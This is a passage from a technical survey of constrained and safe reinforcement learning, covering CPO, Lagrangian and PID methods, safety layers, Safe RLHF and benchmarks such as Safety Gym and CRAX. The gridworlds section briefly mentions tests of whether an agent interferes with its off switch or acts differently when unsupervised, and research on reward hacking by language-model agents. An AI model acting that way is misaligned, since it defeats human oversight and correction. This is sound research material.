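J_C is a policy's expected discounted cost. The average runs over the old policy's states and the new policy's actions. D(s) measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in state s, and ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. A corresponding lower bound holds for reward.

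These bounds give an ideal update, which maximises the lower bound on reward while keeping the upper bound on cost within the limit d. If the first policy is within the limit, every later one is too, and the expected return never falls. But when γ is close to 1, the terms containing D(s) are so large that this update would hardly change the policy.

CPO therefore drops those terms and uses a trust region, a cap δ on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies. This allows larger steps but weakens the guarantee to

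J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

In the experiments, γ was 0.995 and δ was 0.01, which makes the last term about 5,600ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 200. With a limit of 10, the bound is therefore uninformative once ε exceeds about 0.034.

### The update that CPO computes

Even the trust-region problem is too hard to solve exactly for a network with thousands of weights. CPO replaces the reward and the cost with straight-line approximations and solves

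maximise gᵀΔ subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

where Δ is the change in the weights, g and b are the slopes of reward and cost, c is the current cost minus the limit, and H describes how quickly the policy changes as the weights do.

Suppose the two-route robot takes the short route with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and CPO adjusts θ using exact slopes. The limit of 0.02 falls per trip corresponds to p = 0.4. From p = 0.30, the trust region lets p rise to 0.37. The next full step would exceed the limit, so CPO uses the linearised constraint to shorten it, aiming for p = 0.40. The step ends at 0.4005 because p is not a linear function of θ. CPO then tries shorter steps until the predicted number of falls per trip is within the limit.

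If no step satisfies both conditions, CPO takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as far as the trust region allows, regardless of reward. Starting from p = 0.9, the robot needs seven recovery steps to reach 0.45, and an ordinary update then brings p to about 0.40. Until then, the robot breaks the limit in every batch of trips.

The theoretical guarantee therefore does not cover the implementation that Achiam and colleagues ran, which uses linear approximations, gradients estimated from samples, and a trust region instead of the full penalty. To allow for the resulting errors, they added a safety margin to the cost in most experiments. This margin was the probability, predicted by a second network, of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps.

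### Running in circles and collecting apples

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, an agent earned reward for running around a circle but had to stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, the agent earned a reward of 10 for each apple and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb it touched. The agents were a point that moves on a plane, a four-legged "ant" and, in Circle only, a humanoid.

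"Constrained Policy Optimization" compares its algorithm, CPO, with a method that takes the same kind of trust-region step but gradually adjusts a Lagrange multiplier. CPO brought the average cost close to the limit and kept it approximately there in all five combinations of agent and task. The other method usually satisfied the limit by the end of training but often overshot or overcorrected on the way. In the Circle task, the ant trained with this method stayed roughly within the limit until about update 350, when it learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point-mass agents within the limit but could greatly reduce their reward.

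Fixed penalties did worse. With a penalty of 1, the ant in Circle incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn reward. CPO avoids the need to search for the right penalty because it computes its multipliers from scratch at every update.

Most of the published curves show the cost with the safety margin included, because that is the quantity CPO constrained. In a separate comparison of the true cost, CPO nearly met the limit without the margin and came closer with it. The curves are also averages over five or ten training runs, so they do not show that every run stayed within the limit.

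Researchers still build on this update. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same trust-region step.

### Learning the multiplier

Learning the Lagrange multiplier λ is simpler than computing it at every update. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) subtracts λ times the cost from the reward at each step and trains a single critic on the result. As in Borkar's actor-critic algorithm, λ changes more slowly than the policy and the critic.

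Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) also handles limits that can't be written as a discounted sum, such as a limit on the probability of a crash. The critic learns a discounted cost to guide the policy, while the penalty weight λ is updated using the actual constraint. RCPO provably converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint if every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies it. This guarantee applies only at convergence, and in practice training stops earlier.

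Tessler and colleagues used RCPO, which adapts the penalty multiplier during training, to train six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%. Three finished slightly above the limit. The highest, Half-Cheetah, used 26.7% and earned a reward of 1,547, whereas a fixed penalty of 0.1 held its torque to 13.9% but left it with a reward of about zero. RCPO did badly on Walker2d, which earned 592 and used 25.2%. With no penalty, the same robot earned 3,364 and met the limit at 24.6%.

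### Why the multiplier overshoots

The two-route robot's best response switches abruptly at λ = 30, so a policy that follows the multiplier can swing between breaking the limit and being needlessly cautious. A neural network changes gradually, which smooths the swings but does not remove them.

Suppose that after each large batch of trips, λ changes by 200 × (falls per trip − 0.02), and p then changes by 0.2 × (1.5 − 0.05λ). p starts at its correct value of 0.4, but λ starts at 20. The middle column below follows this rule, and the right-hand column adds a correction explained later.

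| Update | p, usual rule | p, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

At update 10, the robot is back near the limit, but λ has risen to about 40, so p keeps falling. The swings continue indefinitely because reward and cost are both linear in p and nothing damps them.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The usual rule adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller oscillates in just this way. Stooke and colleagues borrowed the engineers' standard remedy, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

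λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × sum of past excesses + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The proportional term responds to the excess immediately. In the right-hand column of the table, K_P = 1,000 and p settles within 15 updates. The derivative term responds to a rising cost, so it can act before the cost reaches the limit. The integral term is still needed, because the proportional term alone, at this strength, would raise λ to 30 only if the robot took the short route on every trip.

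In tests on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, the usual rule oscillated or overshot in most environments. Adding a proportional term damped the oscillations, and a derivative term removed the overshoot in one task with a four-legged robot. Raising K_I alone also stopped the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot received less reward. Stooke and colleagues trained separate critics for reward and cost because a single critic like the one in RCPO has to relearn its values whenever λ changes.

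*Saute RL* (2022), by a different group, reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian training, even after considerable tuning. In one task with a simulated car, the average safety cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the 99th percentile was 83 with PID and 64 without. PID control clearly solves the problem in the two-route example, but its benefit in deep learning seems to depend on the task and the implementation.

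### A correction after the network

An average limit is the wrong tool when a single violation is unacceptable, as it may be for the temperature in a data centre. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, added a safety layer that corrects each action after the policy network proposes it. Before reinforcement learning starts, another network learns from recorded transitions how strongly each part of an action affects a measured quantity c:

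c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa

If the proposed action would push c above its limit C, the layer substitutes the nearest action that does not:

a* = a − λg(s), with λ = max(0, (c(s) + g(s)ᵀa − C)/(g(s)ᵀg(s)))

Suppose a ball at position 0.85 must stay at or below 0.9, and g is 0.1. A proposed speed of 1 would take it to 0.95. The formula gives λ = 5 and cuts the speed to 0.5, so the ball reaches exactly 0.9. The layer computes a new λ for each action. The formula assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time.

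The layer does the same job as the filters that control engineers build, but it learns the effect of actions from data and predicts only one step ahead. The cart from the discussion of Simplex shows why one step can be too short. If the cart is 0.6 m from the wall and holds its speed of 2 m/s for 0.1 s, it ends up 0.4 m away, which satisfies a minimum distance of 0.1 m. But it now needs 0.5 m to stop. Dalal and colleagues restrict their method to systems where an action's consequences appear quickly, and begin correcting actions some distance before the real boundary.

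"Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces" tested its safety layer on two tasks with a ball and two with a spaceship. In ten training runs per task, the learner with the layer never violated a constraint. It also learned faster than learners without the layer, and in the spaceship tasks it was the only one that learned a useful policy. Penalising the learner near the walls instead led to many violations at all six margins tested.

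The count of zero violations excludes pretraining, which used 1,000 episodes of random actions per task and ended an episode whenever the object crossed a limit. Dalal and colleagues proved only that the formula gives the nearest permitted action under the linear model, and they did not bound the model's error.

### Seven ways to write the limit

CPO and the safety layer enforce different kinds of constraint. Wachi and colleagues collect seven kinds and work out how they relate:

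| What must stay within the limit | How strictly |
|---|---|
| Total cost of a run | On average |
| Number of visits to unsafe states | On average |
| Chance of ever entering an unsafe state | As a probability |
| Cost at each step, with a separate limit for each | On average |
| Total cost of a run | With probability one |
| Cost at each step, with one fixed limit | With probability one |
| Cost at each step, with a limit that can change | With probability one |

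A limit on the average number of unsafe visits is a limit on average total cost, where each visit costs 1. It also limits the chance of ever entering an unsafe state, because that chance is never larger than the average number of visits. However, it can be much stricter than limiting the chance directly. For the robot that falls ten times in one run out of 500, the average is 0.02 falls per run, ten times the 0.002 chance of falling at all.

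Wachi and colleagues also use the remaining budget to convert a limit on a run's total cost into limits on each step. They apply the same argument to averages and conclude that limits on the average cost at each step can express a limit on the average total. That works only if each step's limit can depend on the cost the policy has already incurred, but their definition gives each step a fixed limit. Suppose the robot makes two trips with a total limit of 0.02 expected falls. It may use the whole allowance on either trip. Fixed limits that permit both choices must be at least 0.02 per trip, so they also permit a total of 0.04.

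Their survey also records what safety guarantee, if any, each method offers. Of the 18 methods that learn by acting under a limit on average total cost, twelve have no guarantee in the survey's table, including CPO, RCPO and the PID method. Five are safe only after convergence. Only DOPE, which starts from a known safe policy, is also safe during training.

### Learning about harm by causing it

Control engineers object that such a learner discovers the constraint by violating it. Cohen and Belta raised a similar objection to learned safety certificates. Dalal and colleagues, who work in machine learning, agree that a learner without prior knowledge has to violate a constraint often enough for the bad outcomes to affect its value estimates.

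CPO has this problem because it estimates the slope of the cost from harmful events. If the two-route robot takes the short route on 30% of its trips, it has a 47% chance of completing 50 trips without a fall, in which case CPO would estimate the slope as zero. Larger batches give better estimates but involve more harm. CPO's experiments used at least 50,000 steps per update, and a robot that fell as often as its limit allows would fall about 1,000 times in 50,000 trips.

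Stooke and colleagues reply that in some settings the aim is to limit the rate of harmful events, such as wear on a robot's parts. They add that it may be impossible to rule out every hazard beforehand by restricting states or actions, so the learner has to find some itself. This argument is reasonable for minor damage such as scraped paint, but not for injuries to people.

Wachi and colleagues recommend learning from existing records when there is enough data, since training then causes no new harm. But records without any falls still don't show the learner what leads to one. Dalal and colleagues point to industrial systems that hand control to a cautious backup when a warning limit is crossed. If that limit is well inside the dangerous one, a learner can cross it repeatedly without damage. This is probably the best reply for physical machines, but it needs the kind of backup that engineers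 built for Simplex.

### The same mathematics for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer, using a reward model fitted to their judgements. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Josef Dai and colleagues fitted a reward model to judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model to judgements of harm. They then used a Lagrange multiplier to maximise expected reward under a limit on expected cost, and repeated the process for three rounds. The limit again applies to an average, so nine responses with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 9. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines a response as safe if its cost is at most zero, which makes the last of these unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*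 (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes a constraint that holds with high confidence. SafeDPO, also from 2025, replaces the reinforcement learning stage with supervised learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost during generation.

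## Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks since 2019

The results published by 2018 did not show whether constrained policy optimisation (CPO) was safer than a safety layer. Achiam and colleagues had tested CPO on robots that ran in circles or collected apples, and compared graphs of average cost during training. Dalal and colleagues had tested their safety layer on balls and spaceships, and counted how often the object crossed a limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei pointed out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that the field had no standard tasks or agreed measure. García and Fernández had thought a common benchmark hard to design because each definition of safety leads to a different policy. Most benchmarks since 2019 have defined safety as keeping average cost below a limit.

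### AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an earlier collection from DeepMind, covered a wider range of problems. It turned eight safety problems into grid worlds of at most 10 × 10 squares. One tests whether an agent respects safety limits while it is still learning. Others test whether it interferes with its off switch or behaves differently when no supervisor is present.

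Each world has a reward that the agent sees and a performance score that is hidden from it. In one world, a box blocks the way to the goal. Reaching the goal earns 50, and each step subtracts 1. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the totals for two routes. The shorter route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and earns a reward of 45, but a hidden penalty of 10 lowers its performance score to 35. The other route takes two more steps, pushes the box sideways and scores 43 on both measures.

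Leike and colleagues tested two deep learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, in their gridworlds. With some tuning, both learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but they did badly on the hidden scores wherever the two differed. This was expected, since neither agent had a mechanism for avoiding harm that the reward left out. Leike and colleagues suggested using gridworlds as a minimal check, because an algorithm that fails in them is unlikely to be safe in more complicated environments.

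Researchers now use the same gridworlds to test language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents the grids as text and tells the model which symbol it controls and which actions it can take, but nothing about rewards or safety. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* adds five office versions of the problems, including a database migration.

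### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) replaced grids with simulated robots. Point moves on a flat surface, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. A robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places. Five kinds of object can get in its way:

| Object | What it is | What counts as unsafe |
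|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the floor | Entering it |
| Vase | A small, fragile block | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A fixed obstacle | Touching it |
| Button | A button other than the current target | Pressing it |
| Gremlin | A moving object | Touching it |

Each combination of robot and task has three levels. Level 0 has no dangerous objects, level 1 has some and level 2 has many, which makes 18 environments with constraints and nine without. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising a route.

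The safety cost is separate from the reward. It is 1 at each time step when the robot does something unsafe, and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and in the published experiments the limit on the expected total cost per episode was 25.

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the average return, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. With a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just met the limit. Any policy over the limit ranks below every policy within it, so a robot that stands still in a safe place ranks above one that completes the task at an average cost of 26. In the grid worlds, by contrast, an agent that does nothing may score below one that reaches the goal unsafely.

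The first comparison used PPO and TRPO, two common algorithms that limit how far each update changes the policy, along with versions that adjust a Lagrange multiplier. These are the averages over all 18 environments, where unconstrained PPO scores 1 on every measure:

| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
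| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit but lost at least two thirds of the return. CPO kept most of the return but exceeded the limit in nearly every environment. This contradicted the 2017 results, though Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers. Ray and colleagues blame CPO's approximation errors and infer that the new environments are harder. But they also tested a weaker version of CPO, without the network that predicted unsafe states, which had given the method its safety margin in most of the 2017 experiments.

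Doggo learned to walk and achieved high returns without constraints, but none of the constrained methods taught it to walk safely. CPO kept about 55% of PPO's return but exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of zero, and TRPO-Lagrangian's return was about 5% of PPO's.

### Twenty-five unsafe steps

Ray and colleagues argued for their definition of safety and proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. They rejected risk measures on the return because these mix safety with performance, and they rejected requiring every action to be reversible because this rules out good actions as well as bad ones. Users of the software choose the cost limit, but 25 became the usual choice in later benchmarks.

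The limit applies to time steps rather than separate accidents. A robot that leans against one pillar for 25 steps incurs the same total cost as one that hits 25 vases in 25 separate steps. Touching two objects in the same step still has a cost of 1, and a hard collision adds no more cost than a light one.

The permitted harm also adds up during training. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a run that exactly met the limit throughout would contain 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, so the same calculation gives 2.5 million. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that standard model-free methods that store no past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. They suggest that methods with a memory or a model could reduce the number of these experiences.

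Another criticism is that someone still has to write the cost function, and may leave out a kind of harm. Ray and colleagues reply that a system can learn costs from human judgements, just as it can learn rewards. Safe RLHF later learned costs this way for language models. Ray and colleagues also expect costs to transfer better than rewards, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever task the robot has.

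### safe-control-gym

Safety Gym doesn't provide equations for the robot's motion, so many methods from control engineering can't be applied to it directly. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a survey from Angela Schoellig's group, found that no simulator both offered a single interface for control and reinforcement learning and supplied what is known about the robot's dynamics.

The same group built one. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, provide a cart-pole and two simplified quadrotors, one that moves only up and down and one that moves in a vertical plane. Each has to hold a position or follow a path. For the simplest quadrotor, the software supplies the equation

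z̈ = T/m − g

where z is the height, T the thrust and m the mass. A control engineer can use this equation to design a linear-quadratic regulator, while a model-free learner can ignore it. To make the scores comparable, the learner's reward can be the negative of the quadratic cost that the controller minimises.

Constraints can apply to the robot's state, its actions or both, whereas Safety Gym constrains only the state. Each constraint takes the form c(x, u) ≤ 0, where x is the state and u is the action, and must hold at every step. A quadrotor that exceeds its height limit once has therefore broken the constraint, whatever its average height.

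The software can also make the supplied model inaccurate by changing masses and lengths, adding sensor noise or pushing the robot as wind would. For example, if the true mass is 10% higher than the model's, the thrust calculated for hovering leaves the quadrotor accelerating downwards at g/11, or about 0.9 m/s². Researchers can measure how well each method copes with such an error.

Yuan and colleagues designed safe-control-gym to compare control performance, safety and the amount of data each method needs. The comparison is fairer to control engineering than Safety Gym's, but the choice of systems also favours control engineering. The largest system has six state variables and a short set of equations, whereas Safety Gym's Doggo robot has 12 controls and repeatedly makes and breaks contact with the ground, so a method that does well on one suite may be unusable on the other.

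### Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym depended on a software package whose developers stopped supporting it after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym as *Safety-Gymnasium*, using software that was still maintained. They added robots, camera images, tasks with a speed limit, and tasks in which several learners each control part of one body. They also released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. Other benchmarks have since used OmniSafe, another 2023 library from the same group, as a reference implementation.

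In the six single-learner speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut PPO's cost by 98% and its reward by 45%. The navigation tasks, which descend from Safety Gym, were harder. Counting the published scores for four methods gives this comparison:

| Method | Navigation tasks within the limit (of 20) | Of those, reward below a tenth of PPO's | Speed tasks within the limit (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 6 | 5 |
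| PID Lagrangian | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| CPO | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 0 | 4 |

PPO-Lagrangian looks the safest, with 14 results within the limit, but in six of them the robot achieved almost nothing. CPO was within the limit less often, but when it was, the robot usually did some useful work. The PID version had worse final navigation scores than PPO-Lagrangian, although Ji and colleagues found that it spent less of its training far above the limit.

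The same algorithms produced widely varying results when run from different code libraries. On a task where the Point robot presses buttons, CPO earned 12% of PPO's reward with SafePO, 70% with OpenAI's code and 3% with a third library. Its cost was 1.6, 3.0 and 3.3 times the limit, respectively. An algorithm reported to beat CPO may therefore have outperformed only one implementation of it.

Speed-limit tasks are still used in more recent work. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) tests CA-MAMBA, a method that learns a model of the environment, on versions with several learners. With two learners controlling a Half-Cheetah, CA-MAMBA met a strict cost limit after 1 million steps with a reward of 1,481. Two model-free methods met the limit with rewards of 1,317 and 1,138, but only after 10 million steps. On two versions of the four-legged ant, CA-MAMBA still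 exceeded the cost limits after 1 million steps, while MAPPO-Lagrangian, one of the model-free methods, met both limits after 10 million.

### Recorded data and industrial problems

The DSRL benchmark has 38 tasks for offline learning, which means training only on existing data. According to *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, the driving simulator MetaDrive, and Bullet-Safety-Gym, which has shorter episodes and includes a drone.

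Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) object in *SafeOR-Gym* that most benchmarks are about robots. They offer nine problems from operations research, the field where constrained decision processes began, with applications in energy, manufacturing and supply chains. The constraints are more structured than "avoid this object", and some decisions are whole numbers, such as how many machines to run. Existing algorithms handled some of the problems, but others exposed what they call fundamental limitations.

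### CRAX and the cost of reliable results

Training a robot repeatedly takes so much computation that the Safety Gym experiments used only three runs per environment. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) moved the whole simulation onto a graphics processor. On three tasks shared by both suites, its top speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full set of experiments, which took two weeks, would otherwise have taken nearly a year.

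CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, some adapted from Safety-Gymnasium and some new, such as a humanoid that must crouch under a low ceiling. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe methods and ordinary PPO for 500 million steps, ten times each, with the usual limit of 25:

| Method | Highest reward within the limit (of 24) | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| P3O, which raises a penalty after violations | 8 | 71% |
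| FOCOPS, a trust-region method | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO, which alternates between reward and cost | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO without constraints | 2 | 12% |
| PID Lagrangian | 1 | 79% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 50% |
| Sauté, which adds the remaining budget to the state | 1 | 25% |

As in the earlier benchmarks, PPO-Lagrangian mostly stays within the limit but earns little reward. P3O earns the most reward but exceeds the limit in more than a quarter of the tasks. Unconstrained PPO wins two of the eight easiest tasks, ending up within the limit even though it isn't trained to, so those two tasks don't test how a method handles constraints.

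The extra runs also show how unreliable small experiments are. The 95% confidence interval on a final score extended about 90% of the average in each direction with two runs, 40% with three, and 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar scores, so the interval was narrower than it was after 20 runs. The gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym is probably too large, and appears in too many environments, to be due to chance, but rankings on a single task from three runs are not very reliable.

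Tuning can change the ranking too. Lowering PPO's limit on how far an update can move the policy from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods on the box-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of FOCOPS, which had been beating them. This setting has nothing to do with safety, so the original ranking on that task partly reflected how well the underlying learner was tuned. Cost was less sensitive to tuning and stayed near its limit for most settings of PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version and FOCOPS.

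Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with safety limits of 15 and 35, to address the objection that everyone tests a single limit. The algorithm adapted to both. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it.

### Violations during training

CRAX measures harm during training by averaging only the cost above the limit, using evaluations made as training proceeds. A learner whose average cost stayed at 24 throughout would get the best possible score, zero, although its cost rate in Safety Gym would be 0.024, just under the maximum allowed. Ray and colleagues preferred to count every unsafe step in Safety Gym because each one carries risk. They acknowledged that their measure can't distinguish steady behaviour from wild swings with the same average. CRAX's measure can do so if the swings cross the limit.

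By CRAX's measure, P3O was the worst of the four methods compared on all but one of the easy tasks. On the humanoid speed-limit task, P3O's average excess over the limit during training was larger than the limit itself. Three of the four methods exceeded the limit at some point on that task, though all four met it at the end. The PID version of PPO-Lagrangian violated constraints less than the standard version on every task where either violated them, as it was designed to.

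Control engineers would add a safety filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tests such filters on Safety-Gymnasium and reports that they greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training, while the learners performed as well as or better than standard constrained methods. The filter must be permissive enough to leave good actions available, and it requires knowledge of the system that the standard methods don't need.

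### What an average can hide

Suppose a Safety Gym robot spends two of 100 episodes entirely inside a hazard and does nothing unsafe in the other 98. Its average cost is 20, which is within the cost limit. PID training in the Sauté experiments was a less extreme case, with a 99th-percentile cost about six times the average.

Averaging over tasks can also hide failures. Ji and colleagues write that every safe algorithm's average cost on the speed tasks was within the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost averaged 0.98 times the limit over the six tasks, but only because low costs on other tasks offset its cost on the humanoid, which was 2.38 times the limit.

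CRAX's formal definition requires the expected cost to stay within the limit from every state, but its test is less strict, averaging the cost over 128 episodes. Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated only expected cost, but say users can extend CRAX to other kinds of constraint. Both Safety Gym and CRAX provide a cost at every step, so researchers could report the worst 1% of episodes without new software.

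### From simulators to hardware

None of the scores above comes from a physical robot, though Gu and colleagues credit these benchmarks with helping the field move towards real applications. Ji and colleagues concede that their results may not transfer to complex real-world settings and leave hardware tests for future work. Yuan and colleagues chose simulation so that more people could take part, and the disturbances in their simulation imitate some of the problems that occur on a real machine.

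Perception is one of the larger gaps. In Safety Gym, each of the robot's distance sensors detects only one kind of object, and by default the software calculates the readings from the objects' true positions. The robot therefore never has to tell a vase from a pillar. When Tomilin and colleagues gave learners camera images instead, no method learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks, even without constraints. On the other three, the learners earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit.
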